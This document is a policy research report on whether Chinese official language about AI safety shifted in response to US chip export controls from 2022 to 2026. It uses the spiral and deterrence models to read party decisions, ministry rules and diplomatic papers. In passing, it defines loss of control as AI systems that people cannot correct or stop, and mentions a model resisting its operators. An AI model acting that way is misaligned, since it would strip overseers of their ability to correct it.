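# Chinese Official Language on AI Safety Since the 2022 US Chip Export Controls

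## Background on the chip controls, China's official texts and the word for safety

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and it has revised these export controls repeatedly since. Over the next four years, Chinese party and state bodies issued chatbot rules, a Communist Party decision, diplomatic initiatives and technical frameworks that address AI safety. By 2026 they were also issuing statements about AI systems that people might be unable to correct or stop.

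In this report, "reactivity" means how far Chinese positions on AI safety change in response to US government actions. International relations scholars have two standard, opposing models of how states respond to pressure. In the spiral model, pressure makes a fearful state more hostile. In the deterrence model, firmness restrains a rival and concessions encourage it. Testing either model against the Chinese record requires knowing when the US acted, which Chinese texts matter, and how to read the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". The record examined here is official language, meaning texts and speeches from party or state bodies. Chinese scholars and companies have their own views, which are often more alarmed.

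### The US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, announced the first of its chip controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It added high-performance chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to the list of goods that need a licence. Exporters also needed a licence to supply Chinese supercomputers, or Chinese factories making chips beyond set thresholds (for processors, a 14 or 16 nanometre process or finer). Americans needed a licence to help factories making such chips. If a factory was Chinese-owned, officials would review export applications with a presumption of denial. The equipment rules took effect on 7 October, the limits on help from Americans on 12 October and the limits on the chips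 themselves on 21 October. Officials justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance, and did not mention AI safety.

The US had restricted chip sales to China before 2022. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) traces the restrictions to 2015, when Washington stopped Intel and others from supplying Chinese supercomputing laboratories. The 2022 rules went much further, covering a whole class of chips and the means of producing them.

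The 2022 rules had a modest effect at first because Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, soon had compliant versions for China and because of Chinese stockpiling, according to a history of Chinese AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The bureau therefore revised the rules on 17 October 2023. Under *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the speed at which chips exchange data was no longer a criterion. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly computing power for a given area of silicon. To stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rules by buying through foreign subsidiaries, the bureau also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with a parent in China. The chip rules applied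 from 16 November 2023, and the bureau made a smaller update in April 2024.

The last big Biden-era package on chipmaking followed on 2 December 2024. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on three types of software. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, its register of restricted buyers. One of the package's two stated objectives was to slow China's development of advanced AI. The bureau warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. American officials were therefore using frontier risk, the risk of severe harm from the most capable systems, as an argument for denying China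 chips. Chinese texts on AI governance also link AI risk to chip controls, but they do so by objecting to export controls or technological blockade, in a passage that can be called the grievance clause.

Then the sequence gets messy.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the bureau announced the diffusion rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It covered advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained system. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, explained that exporters would have needed a licence for any destination, and that licences would probably have been approved up to a cap for many countries and refused for the more sensitive ones. According to Nikakhtar, in *BIS Rescinds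 AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal on 12 May 2025 and issued new guidance the next day, which is why both dates are cited. Nobody enforced the rule, but it remained in the regulations for another eighteen months.

Meanwhile the administration had tightened controls on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip built for the Chinese market. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Fortune (2025) added that the restriction also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. The administration reversed itself in mid-July, when Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences. In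 August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

The next loosening covered the H200, a far stronger chip. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and on 13 January 2026 the bureau published the terms in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial. The legal text, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January and sets several conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. The exporter must certify that these sales will not delay any American order. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

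That last condition can make such chips subject to a 25% import duty. Trump proclaimed the duty on 14 January, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes. Shipments to China from third countries still face a presumption of denial, so a chip made abroad has to enter the United States on its way to China, and it can incur the duty there.

By 2026 Beijing was turning down chips that Washington was willing to sell, so the dispute was not only about US restrictions and Chinese resentment of them. According to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but by July a US trade official said very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

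The latest change came in November 2026, as Trump set off for a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), targets Chinese companies' practice of renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 570 chips at 21,000 units each, the ceiling the January rule set for a single chip. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are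 exempt. Exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. The new rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, which had already ended in practice.

The bureau's release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, but Morrison Foerster and Reuters both say the rule was announced on Monday 16 November. The rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi. Reuters noted in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), published by The Korea Times, that Trump often makes tech threats or takes punitive action before such meetings. Reuters also pointed to a domestic motive, since the Commerce Department was being criticized over chip smuggling and the Treasury and the National Security Council had written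 the rule.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a long-term expansion of the controls "in fits and starts". This unevenness helps in testing whether Chinese official language reacts to the controls. If the controls had only tightened, any trend in the language would line up with them. Because Washington loosened them in mid-2025 and again that winter, one can check whether Chinese texts softened afterwards. One can also ask which American actions Beijing should have reacted to, since Chinese officials could read the diffusion rule even though it never restricted a shipment.

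### Which Chinese texts carry weight, and with whom

China's authorities issue many kinds of documents, and a sentence about AI risk means something different in each. No official table ranks them all, so the order below is provisional. It runs from the most politically authoritative to the least. Foreign policy texts are near the bottom because they contain no orders for anyone in China.

| Text | Who issues it | Main audience | What it is good evidence of |
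|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | The party's top few hundred officials, meeting in plenum | The whole party and state | Priorities for years ahead; every ministry must respond |
| Politburo readout | State media, after a meeting of the two dozen or so top leaders | Officials at every level | The current line, in a few condensed sentences |
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping, or the premier | Party officials or foreign guests, depending on the hall | Direction, with little detail |
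| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Courts, companies, citizens | Settled and enforceable policy |
| Ministry rule | A regulator, often jointly with others | Companies | What that regulator worries about and will punish |
| Foreign ministry initiative | The foreign ministry | Other governments | The diplomatic position |
| Technical standard | A standards committee | Engineers and compliance staff | How officials think a risk works in practice |

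China's official texts differ in both party authority and legal force. A Central Committee decision ranks highest, but companies are not fined for breaching it, whereas they can quickly be fined for breaking a regulator's much lower-ranking rule. Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that the AI rules usually rest on three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which provide the basis for penalties. China has no general AI law. The State Council, the government's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but by April 2025 more pressing economic problems had taken priority.

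Analysts give party texts more weight than government ones when they want to know what the leadership thinks. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that from 2021 to mid-2023 the leadership treated AI regulation as a way to manage public opinion and left it to ministries, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content. After that, he said, the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted a more direct role. So for Sheehan, a mention of AI safety in a Central Committee text is stronger evidence of the leadership's views than the same words from a ministry. Qiao-Franco and van Beek likewise start from Xi's speeches, which they treat as an authoritative guide to the general direction of policy, though they grant that Xi does not run policy from day to day.

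There are also differences within a rank. When several ministries issue a rule together, the order of their signatures reflects their influence and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, affects budgets and careers. The country's economic planning commission signed the 2023 rules for generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. This suggests that concern for economic growth had gained influence in a field the content regulator had dominated.

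Standards are harder to rank, because Qiao-Franco and van Beek class them as nonbinding guidelines, yet they can matter a great deal in practice. When a rule is vague, companies don't know what compliance involves until somebody writes it down. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, did this for the generative AI rules. It also works closely with the CAC, so its documents give a more technical and detailed view of official thinking than anything from the Politburo. But that detail doesn't show that top leaders endorse the content, and a long list of risks in a TC260 framework should not count for more than one line in a Central Committee decision just because it is longer.

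The audience of an official text matters at least as much as its rank. A diplomat who tells foreign governments that AI must stay under human control commits no Chinese ministry to anything, while the same sentence in a party decision leads officials to draft plans. Foreign ministry statements in support of safety should therefore be read with caution, and so should the ministry's complaints about chip controls, which are weak evidence that the controls changed what Beijing does about AI risk at home.

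### What "AI anquan" can mean

The ordinary Chinese word *anquan* appears in the terms for "national security", "food safety" and "cybersecurity". Official texts apply it to AI in at least four ways.

The oldest use of the word is content control, which means keeping AI systems from producing or spreading material that the party considers harmful to its rule or to social stability. Sheehan told Colville that the party had mostly meant this kind of thing in the past, including ideological security and political stability. The second use is cybersecurity, which covers stolen data, hacked systems and tampered models, and is a natural concern for a body like TC260. The third is public safety, which groups AI with mines, chemical plants and other things whose failure can hurt many people. The fourth is frontier risk, including loss of control (失控, *shikong*), in which AI systems act outside human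 direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them.

By September 2024 Sheehan thought that the official meaning of 人工智能安全 ("AI anquan") was moving closer to the phrase's Western sense and to catastrophic risk. Part of the evidence was that party documents had begun to place it beside large-scale industrial accidents. This shows a move away from censorship, but it is less clear that it shows a move all the way to frontier risk, since an official can worry about AI causing a refinery explosion without having considered that it might escape human control. Some analysts hold that content control is still the main meaning.

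Translation makes this worse. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, where the top leaders hear an expert briefing and Xi sets the party line, Xi called for work on AI's potential risks, for the protection of national security, and for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). Qiao-Franco and van Beek translate the phrase as "safe, reliable and controllable", but "secure, reliable and controllable" would be just as faithful. The Chinese sentence uses *anquan* twice, once for the nation and once for AI. In the English version, a search for "safety" finds nothing, and a search for "security" finds only the nation's. If the second *anquan* were translated as "secure", the English would not mention the safety of AI at all.

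Searching the original Chinese is also unreliable. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and the same characters can mean "safe" or "safety". A search for the set term "AI safety" therefore matches "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable", which does not contain the term, because the characters for "AI" and "safe" are next to each other. That wording has been a stock phrase for years, so a rising count may only reflect officials repeating it.

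The wording of American texts can now mislead in a similar way. Following an executive order, the November 2026 chip rule uses "Super Intelligence" wherever it would once have used "Artificial Intelligence", so a count of mentions of superintelligence in US documents will show a sudden jump that reflects only the change of term.

A slower but better method is to check who issued each text that uses *anquan* and what else appears on the list with it. The word refers to content when it appears next to "positive energy" and "socialist values", and to cybersecurity when it appears next to data leaks. Readers can be confident that the drafters had frontier risk in mind only when the text describes the harm itself, such as a system that evades human control or helps someone build a weapon.

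### What official texts contained before October 2022

By that standard, how much was there before the controls? More than nothing, and nearly all of it in texts of low rank.

The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, aiming to make China the world's leading AI power by 2030. It was overwhelmingly a plan for growth. The Carnegie Endowment's history treats it as the start of a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation under the Ministry of Science and Technology. Qiao-Franco and van Beek are inconsistent about this period. They write that officials have put the harms of AI high on the agenda since 2017, but a few pages later they write that policies from 2015 to 2018 showed little concern for managing risk. The plan gives some support to both readings. It commits to building a system for supervising and evaluating AI *anquan*,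 in wording close to a phrase the Central Committee would adopt seven years later. It also includes a line on international research into "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which is the closest it comes to discussing machines turning against their makers. But it does not explain how this might happen or make anyone responsible for preventing it.

Xi's remarks to the Politburo in 2018 gave AI safety more political weight but added little substance. The word "controllable" may suggest a concern about losing control of AI, but in Chinese technology policy it also describes equipment that foreigners cannot cut off or tamper with. Its use in 2018 is therefore weak evidence that Xi was warning about loss of control.

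The clearest early language came from an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology. In its governance principles of June 2019, the committee set out eight headings for "responsible AI", including fairness, privacy and *anquan* with controllability, and called for continuing study of the risks of future, more advanced AI. In its ethics norms of September 2021, it went further and wrote that people should be able to halt an AI system's operation at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. This fits Sheehan's recollection that, before ChatGPT, the science ministry was the only part of government to refer to loss of human control. The idea was in official circulation a year before the chip controls, so the controls did not introduce it. But the principles and norms came from an advisory body and carried no penalties. They specified no tests and did not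 identify which systems might escape human control or how anyone would notice.

The CAC's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, required companies to register their algorithms, let users switch off personalised recommendations and promote "positive energy". They contain nothing on loss of control. Regulators worried that an app might displace the party's chosen headlines. The Carnegie Endowment adds that officials felt able to be strict because they believed China had largely caught up with the United States in AI. It also says the CAC gained experience and a registration system that it later adapted for chatbots.

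It is less clear whether the grievance clause predates the controls. Qiao-Franco and van Beek date China's vocal campaign for equal participation in AI governance, including its opposition to "exclusive blocs" that obstruct other countries' technology, to around 2019. But the two official texts they cite for it are from November 2022 and May 2024, both after the first controls. Chinese resentment of American chip restrictions certainly predates October 2022, but these citations do not show whether it had already appeared in official texts on AI governance.

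OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 54 days after the first chip rules. Chinese leaders saw the controls as a serious threat to the country's AI development and the chatbot as a sign that it had fallen behind. Anything that Chinese officials began to write about AI in 2023 could therefore be a response to the controls or to ChatGPT.

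## What the spiral and deterrence models predict for safety language

Distinguishing a reaction to the chip controls from a reaction to ChatGPT requires some idea of what the first would look like. The spiral and deterrence models suggest two answers. Both come from *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis, who was writing about the Cold War and the origins of wars. Using them to predict safety language requires an added assumption about what such language is for, and the predictions depend heavily on that assumption.

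### Jervis's two models

The spiral model starts from two states that would be content to keep what they have. They clash because of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large could also threaten Germany's colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

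*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the book, describes the spiral in steps. One state punishes another, expecting better behaviour. The other state, frightened or angry, widens its aims or becomes more willing to fight for them. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and adds more. Two states with a minor quarrel can reach war this way, so conciliation is the better policy under this model.

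The main reason the punisher doesn't notice is that its leaders think their good intentions are obvious. Jervis (1988) recalls in *War and Misperception* that as American troops moved towards the Yalu River during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention because he thought Beijing understood that the United States was no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders still believed that it had no reason for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility.

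In the deterrence model, the rival wants more than it has for reasons other than fear. Concessions do harm because the rival decides that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far. The model therefore recommends firmness from the start.

Jervis thought that supporters of the spiral and deterrence models were mostly disagreeing about the intentions of a particular state, so both models can be right about different countries. The MIT notes list conditions that favour one model or the other, and the case of chips fits some of each. Concessions are riskier when they add to the rival's power, as access to advanced chips plausibly does. But firmness is riskier when the rival sincerely believes its claim is legitimate, and Chinese officials may well believe they have a legitimate claim to buy chips.

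A country can also fit both descriptions at once. Charles Glaser's *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* reworked Jervis's models partly because they overlooked states that are both greedy and insecure. In *Fear Factor*, a later essay for Foreign Affairs, Glaser (2024) judged that China is probably one of these mixed states. They are the hardest to handle because the firm policies that restrain their greed also make them more insecure.

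Worsening relations do not by themselves prove the spiral model, for two reasons. First, *Three Types of Spirals*, by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, defines a spiral as a process in which each side's hostility provokes more from the other. An angry Chinese statement after a chip rule is only half of that process. Second, even a real escalation may reveal a conflict that already existed. Jervis cites the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Japan insisted on dominating China, which the United States would not accept, so the exchange of threats mainly exposed goals that were already incompatible. The embargo is an uncomfortable precedent for the chip controls, which also deny a rival a strategic input.

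### What costly signals add

Later scholars, including Glaser and Andrew Kydd, argued that states can learn about a rival's motives from costly signals, which are actions that a state with bad intentions would not want to take.

Let V be what a state gains from being trusted and c what it loses by sending a signal. A security-seeking state sends the signal if c < V. The signal is informative only if c > V for a greedy state, which then stays silent. Deep arms cuts can meet both conditions, since weapons are worth more to a government that plans to use them. In Kydd's (2000) version, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, c is the risk a state takes by sending the signal. Reassurance can work if trustworthy states will run greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of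 the effects that Kydd's model predicts.

A speech about AI safety does badly on this test. It costs almost nothing to give, so c < V for nearly everyone, and a listener learns little from it. A statement can become costly if the speaker would be penalized for going back on it. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describe credible signals in AI as pledges or commitments whose makers will suffer politically, reputationally or financially if they back down. A promise to test named systems by a certain date, with somebody checking, would fit that description, but the statement "AI must remain under human control" does not.

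Some scholars doubt that costly signals can reveal much about motives between great powers. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive and defensive capabilities are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Advanced chips fit the first condition poorly, since the same processor can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, goes further and finds that great powers are always under the security dilemma and almost always compete. If so, a Chinese drive to catch up in AI is weak evidence of China's motives, because a frightened China and a greedy one would both compete.

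### Three kinds of reactivity

Chinese positions on AI safety could react to Washington in three ways, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Reactivity can appear in volume (how much officials say about safety), content (whether what they say includes grievance clauses) and conduct (whether Beijing refuses talks on AI risk or breaks them off). These can change independently. A government could publish more on safety every year, complain about chips in the same documents and still attend every meeting. It could also walk out of talks without changing its domestic rules. A foreign ministry can cancel a meeting within days, while a party decision takes months to draft, so the lack of an early change in party texts does not show that there was no response.

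Each model's predictions in the table below are based on the assumption that safety language is a form of cooperation, which a government offers when it feels secure enough to be cautious or when a rival's firmness leaves it no better option.

| Kind of reactivity | Spiral model, after US tightening | Spiral model, after US loosening | Deterrence model, after US tightening | Deterrence model, after US loosening |
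|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Less on safety | More on safety | As much or more | Less |
| Content | More grievance clauses | Fewer | Fewer, once complaining proves useless | More, because complaining seems to pay |
| Conduct | Talks refused or broken off | Talks resumed | Talks accepted | Talks made conditional on further concessions |

If safety language increased after every tightening and every loosening of the export controls, the most likely explanation would be something other than chip policy, such as more capable AI.

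Without that assumption, officials might talk about safety to slow down the leading country, or to win support from governments that want a say over AI. If so, pressure would increase the amount of safety language under both models, because a frightened state and an ambitious one would each have reason to want the leader slowed. The first row of the table would then no longer distinguish the models. The rows on content and conduct would be more useful, since they depend less on why officials talk about safety.

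### Four possible outcomes

Suppose first that safety language fell after October 2022. This result would best fit the spiral model, which predicts that leaders who think a rival is crippling their industry will come to see caution as dispensable. It would count against the deterrence model, which predicts that firmness would make Beijing more careful. Defenders of that model could still reply that the controls were too leaky to count as firm, and this reply has some merit given how little the 2022 rules achieved at first. The result would not count against the idea of a mixed state, because the insecure half of such a state would behave this way.

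A rise in safety language would count against the simple form of the spiral model. It would give the deterrence model some support, but one would still have to show that the controls caused the rise, rather than ChatGPT. It would not refute the spiral model's wider claim that pressure breeds hostility, because Beijing could be more worried about AI and more hostile to Washington at the same time.

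If safety language did not respond to the controls at all, neither model would gain support. The result would weaken arguments that use the models to predict, on safety grounds, that the controls will either wreck Chinese cooperation on AI risk or secure it. It would not count against either model as an account of the wider rivalry, since China may be reacting elsewhere. For example, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models with the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the early controls, and that Chinese developers turned to software that needs less computing power. A null result would also fit another of Jervis's arguments, quoted from his book by Domsalla in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, that actors exaggerate how central they are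 to the policies of others.

The remaining possibility is that the language differs by audience, with domestic texts developing independently of US actions while texts for foreigners carry grievances and vary with what Washington had just done. That would support the spiral model only as an account of diplomacy. It would count against any version of either model that treats China as a single actor with one attitude to AI risk. In another passage that Domsalla quotes, Jervis also warned against the common error of seeing other states' behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. The deterrence model would otherwise be unaffected, because a government seeking concessions would also put its complaints where foreigners can read them.

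### Telling a worried state from one seeking advantage

A rise in safety language is the hardest of the four outcomes to interpret. Officials may say that AI is dangerous because they believe it. They may also say it because a global slowdown would set back the leading country most, because saying it pleases third countries, or because it might help get the chip controls lifted. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) judges that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

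"Worried" is also ambiguous, because the spiral model is about fear of the United States, while sincere safety language expresses fear of AI. A government could feel either fear strongly without feeling the other at all, so even proof that Chinese leaders are sincerely alarmed about AI would not show whether American pressure frightens or restrains them.

In a survey experiment, *Quick on the Draw* found that Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as a credible sign of aggression, but did not see the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. An American reading Chinese texts may show a similar bias, taking every grievance at face value and discounting every sentence about safety.

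Jervis's remedy, which Domsalla also quotes, is to ask beforehand what behaviour would count against one's own interpretation. For the Chinese record, five kinds of evidence seem worth naming before looking at the cases.

1. Costs at home. A worried government should impose tests, delays or liability on its own companies, and accept slower growth for it. If the rules burden companies only over political content, they show worry about content.
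2. Audience. Alarm in orders to Chinese officials counts for more than alarm in speeches to foreigners.
3. Whose systems are dangerous. A government seeking advantage has reason to dwell on American models and on remedies that bind the leader. A worried one should also describe how Chinese systems could fail.
4. Timing. Language that follows new AI capabilities or accidents suggests worry about AI. Language that follows chip rules and summits suggests bargaining.
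5. The price of cooperation. A worried government should want some safety measures whether or not it gets chips. If each American concession leads only to a new condition, that favours the deterrence model.

None of these is conclusive. The evidence from audience is weaker when speakers know that outsiders can read what they say. Jervis illustrates this with the historian Robert Seton-Watson's study of a crisis between Britain and Russia under Disraeli. Seton-Watson thought that the British cabinet greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions, and that the czar's private telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even its most suspicious members. But if the czar had known that the British could read the telegrams, he could have used them to deceive, so the cabinet would not have been reassured. Chinese officials know that foreigners read the party's published decisions. Costs at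 home are harder to fake, because Chinese companies bear them whether or not US officials notice.

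## The first year after the controls and the 2023 rules on generative AI

On 16 November 2022, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper on AI ethics to a weapons-treaty meeting in Geneva (Xinhua, 2022). This was forty days after the first chip controls and two weeks before ChatGPT's release. The paper is unusually useful because its drafters could have known about the controls but not about ChatGPT.

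The Chinese central government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) calls on governments to bear worst-case scenarios in mind and build early warning systems. It says developers should avoid the premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences, and should "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans". Near the end, it objects to exclusive groups and the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development".

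Most of this language is older than the chip rules it appears to answer. In December 2021, ten months before the controls, Chinese diplomats released the central government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). They asked for weapons to stay under human control, with "human suspension at any time". They also objected to stretching the idea of national security too far, and wanted "man-made barriers" in science and technology removed. The complaint about barriers was therefore in official texts on AI before October 2022, though the controls may have sharpened it. The 2021 paper blames nobody in particular for the barriers and attributes no motive, whereas by November 2022 the obstruction was being called "malicious".

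### A strict draft and a Politburo meeting

China added domestic AI regulation in the first months after the controls. In December 2022 regulators published rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes. The rules required labels on synthetic media and real-name registration. They were very unlikely to have been a response to ChatGPT, which had been released less than two weeks earlier.

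By the following spring, Chinese leaders had several reasons to regulate AI companies lightly. The Carnegie Endowment puts economic growth in 2022 at 3.1%, the second-lowest figure in at least forty years. Property investment had fallen by a tenth, and crowds had protested against the Covid lockdowns. The export controls also still looked like a grave threat to Chinese AI.

The CAC released a severe draft of the rules anyway, on 11 April 2023. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) gives the text in both languages. The draft required everything a chatbot produced to be "true and accurate". It also required companies to be able to guarantee the truth of their training data, which is impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, by the legal researchers Sun and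 Zeng, concluded that the CAC's main fear was that people would use the technology to manipulate public opinion and mobilise crowds. Any alarm the leadership felt about falling behind had either not yet reached the CAC or not influenced its draft.

The public had until 10 May to comment. Before then, on 28 April, the Politburo met to discuss the economy, and its readout included the sentence 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. Heide translates this in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* as an instruction to attach importance to developing general AI, to build an ecosystem for innovation, and to attach importance to preventing risk. No previous Politburo readout had promoted general AI.

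English translations differ on how much weight the Politburo gave to risk. The Chinese uses the same verb, 重视, for development and for risk prevention. Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, translate the Politburo as giving "attention" to general AI while "prioritizing" risk prevention, which makes risk seem to come first. Jiang and Feng, reporting for the South China Morning Post, describe it as only taking risk prevention "into account". Heide's translation is the closest to the Chinese and gives the two equal weight. The term for general AI, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous. Heide notes that it can mean artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical system with human-level ability in all areas, or simply general-purpose AI.

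The surrounding paragraph of the readout is about industrial policy, including self-reliance in technology, electric cars and charging stations, and does not specify which risks the Politburo had in mind. Pan reports in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence* that a week later Xi urged the country to seize the opportunities of AI to modernise industry. There is little basis for reading concern about loss of control into either the readout or Xi's remarks. Still, the top leadership had now named risk alongside general AI in a text that every ministry had to take seriously.

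Beijing's city government was among the first to respond. Within weeks it issued plans to pool and subsidise computing power, a need it called "urgent". Heide reads this as a clear sign that the export controls were hindering a new Chinese industrial policy. The same plans supported independent testing of models and research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), meaning methods for making AI systems do what people want. Such research is recognisably frontier safety work, but here it appeared in a municipal plan to promote the industry, one of the lowest-ranking kinds of official text.

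### What changed between April and July

The CAC published the final rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The table compares them with the draft.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Companies must take "effective measures" to increase these qualities |
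| Outputs | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Scope | Research, development and use of products, with services to the public | Services to the public only; research and in-house use are exempt |
| Security assessment | Every service, before launch | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
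| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, and report to the authorities |
| Penalties | Those in existing laws; otherwise warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Those in existing laws; otherwise warnings and suspension, with no separate fine |
| Development | One article supporting innovation in algorithms and frameworks | Equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, plus support for chips, shared computing power and public data |

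The changes to the data and output clauses matter most. Under the draft, a company broke the rules if its chatbot made something up. Every language model does this, so companies could not have complied. The final text puts a company in breach only if it did too little to prevent errors, which is a standard companies could meet.

The final rules narrowed the draft's scope less than the best-known English translation of the draft suggests. In that translation, research and development seem to fall under the rules even if the public never sees the product. Sun and Zeng think this is a mistranslation, and that the Chinese already made service to the public a condition. The words "to the public" are in the draft's Chinese, although The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats them as an addition in the final text. The CAC did add an explicit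 exemption for generative AI not offered to the public. Companies wanted one because the draft left it unclear whether a tool licensed to a single firm for its own staff counted as public. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun thought the exemption greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model (段, 蔡 and 金, *平衡与发展*, 2023).

Exempting research is the wrong approach to frontier risk, because a model can help someone make a weapon, or resist its operators, before its developer has sold it to anyone. But neither the draft nor the final rules mention such dangers, so the revision removed no protection against them. Zou and Zhang describe the Interim Measures as aimed particularly at the safety and security of content.

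Removing the fines was also a smaller change than it seems. The maximum was about $15,000, which is little money for a company like Baidu, and the penalties in existing laws still apply.

The CAC relaxed draft requirements that were technically impossible to meet, but it kept its restrictions on political content and tightened some rules that bear on the party's authority. The final list of forbidden material is longer than the draft's, with additions such as material that harms the nation's image. Companies must now report to the authorities any illegal content and any users who break the law, and must keep records on those users. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they don't comply.

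One small addition does look like a result of the export controls. The draft doesn't mention chips, but the final text mentions them twice, once in a list of technologies in which China should innovate independently and once in a line encouraging companies to adopt chips that are 安全可信. The English version of the Interim Measures translates this phrase as "safe and reliable", while DigiChina's translation of the draft, where the phrase described software and data, has "secure and reliable". As with "controllable" in 2018, the drafters were most likely thinking of foreign interference, so "safe" in the English version probably doesn't refer to AI safety.

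### Who wanted softer rules

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the draft met unprecedented resistance from Chinese experts on AI policy. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to a limited group a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar amendments, as did other large companies.

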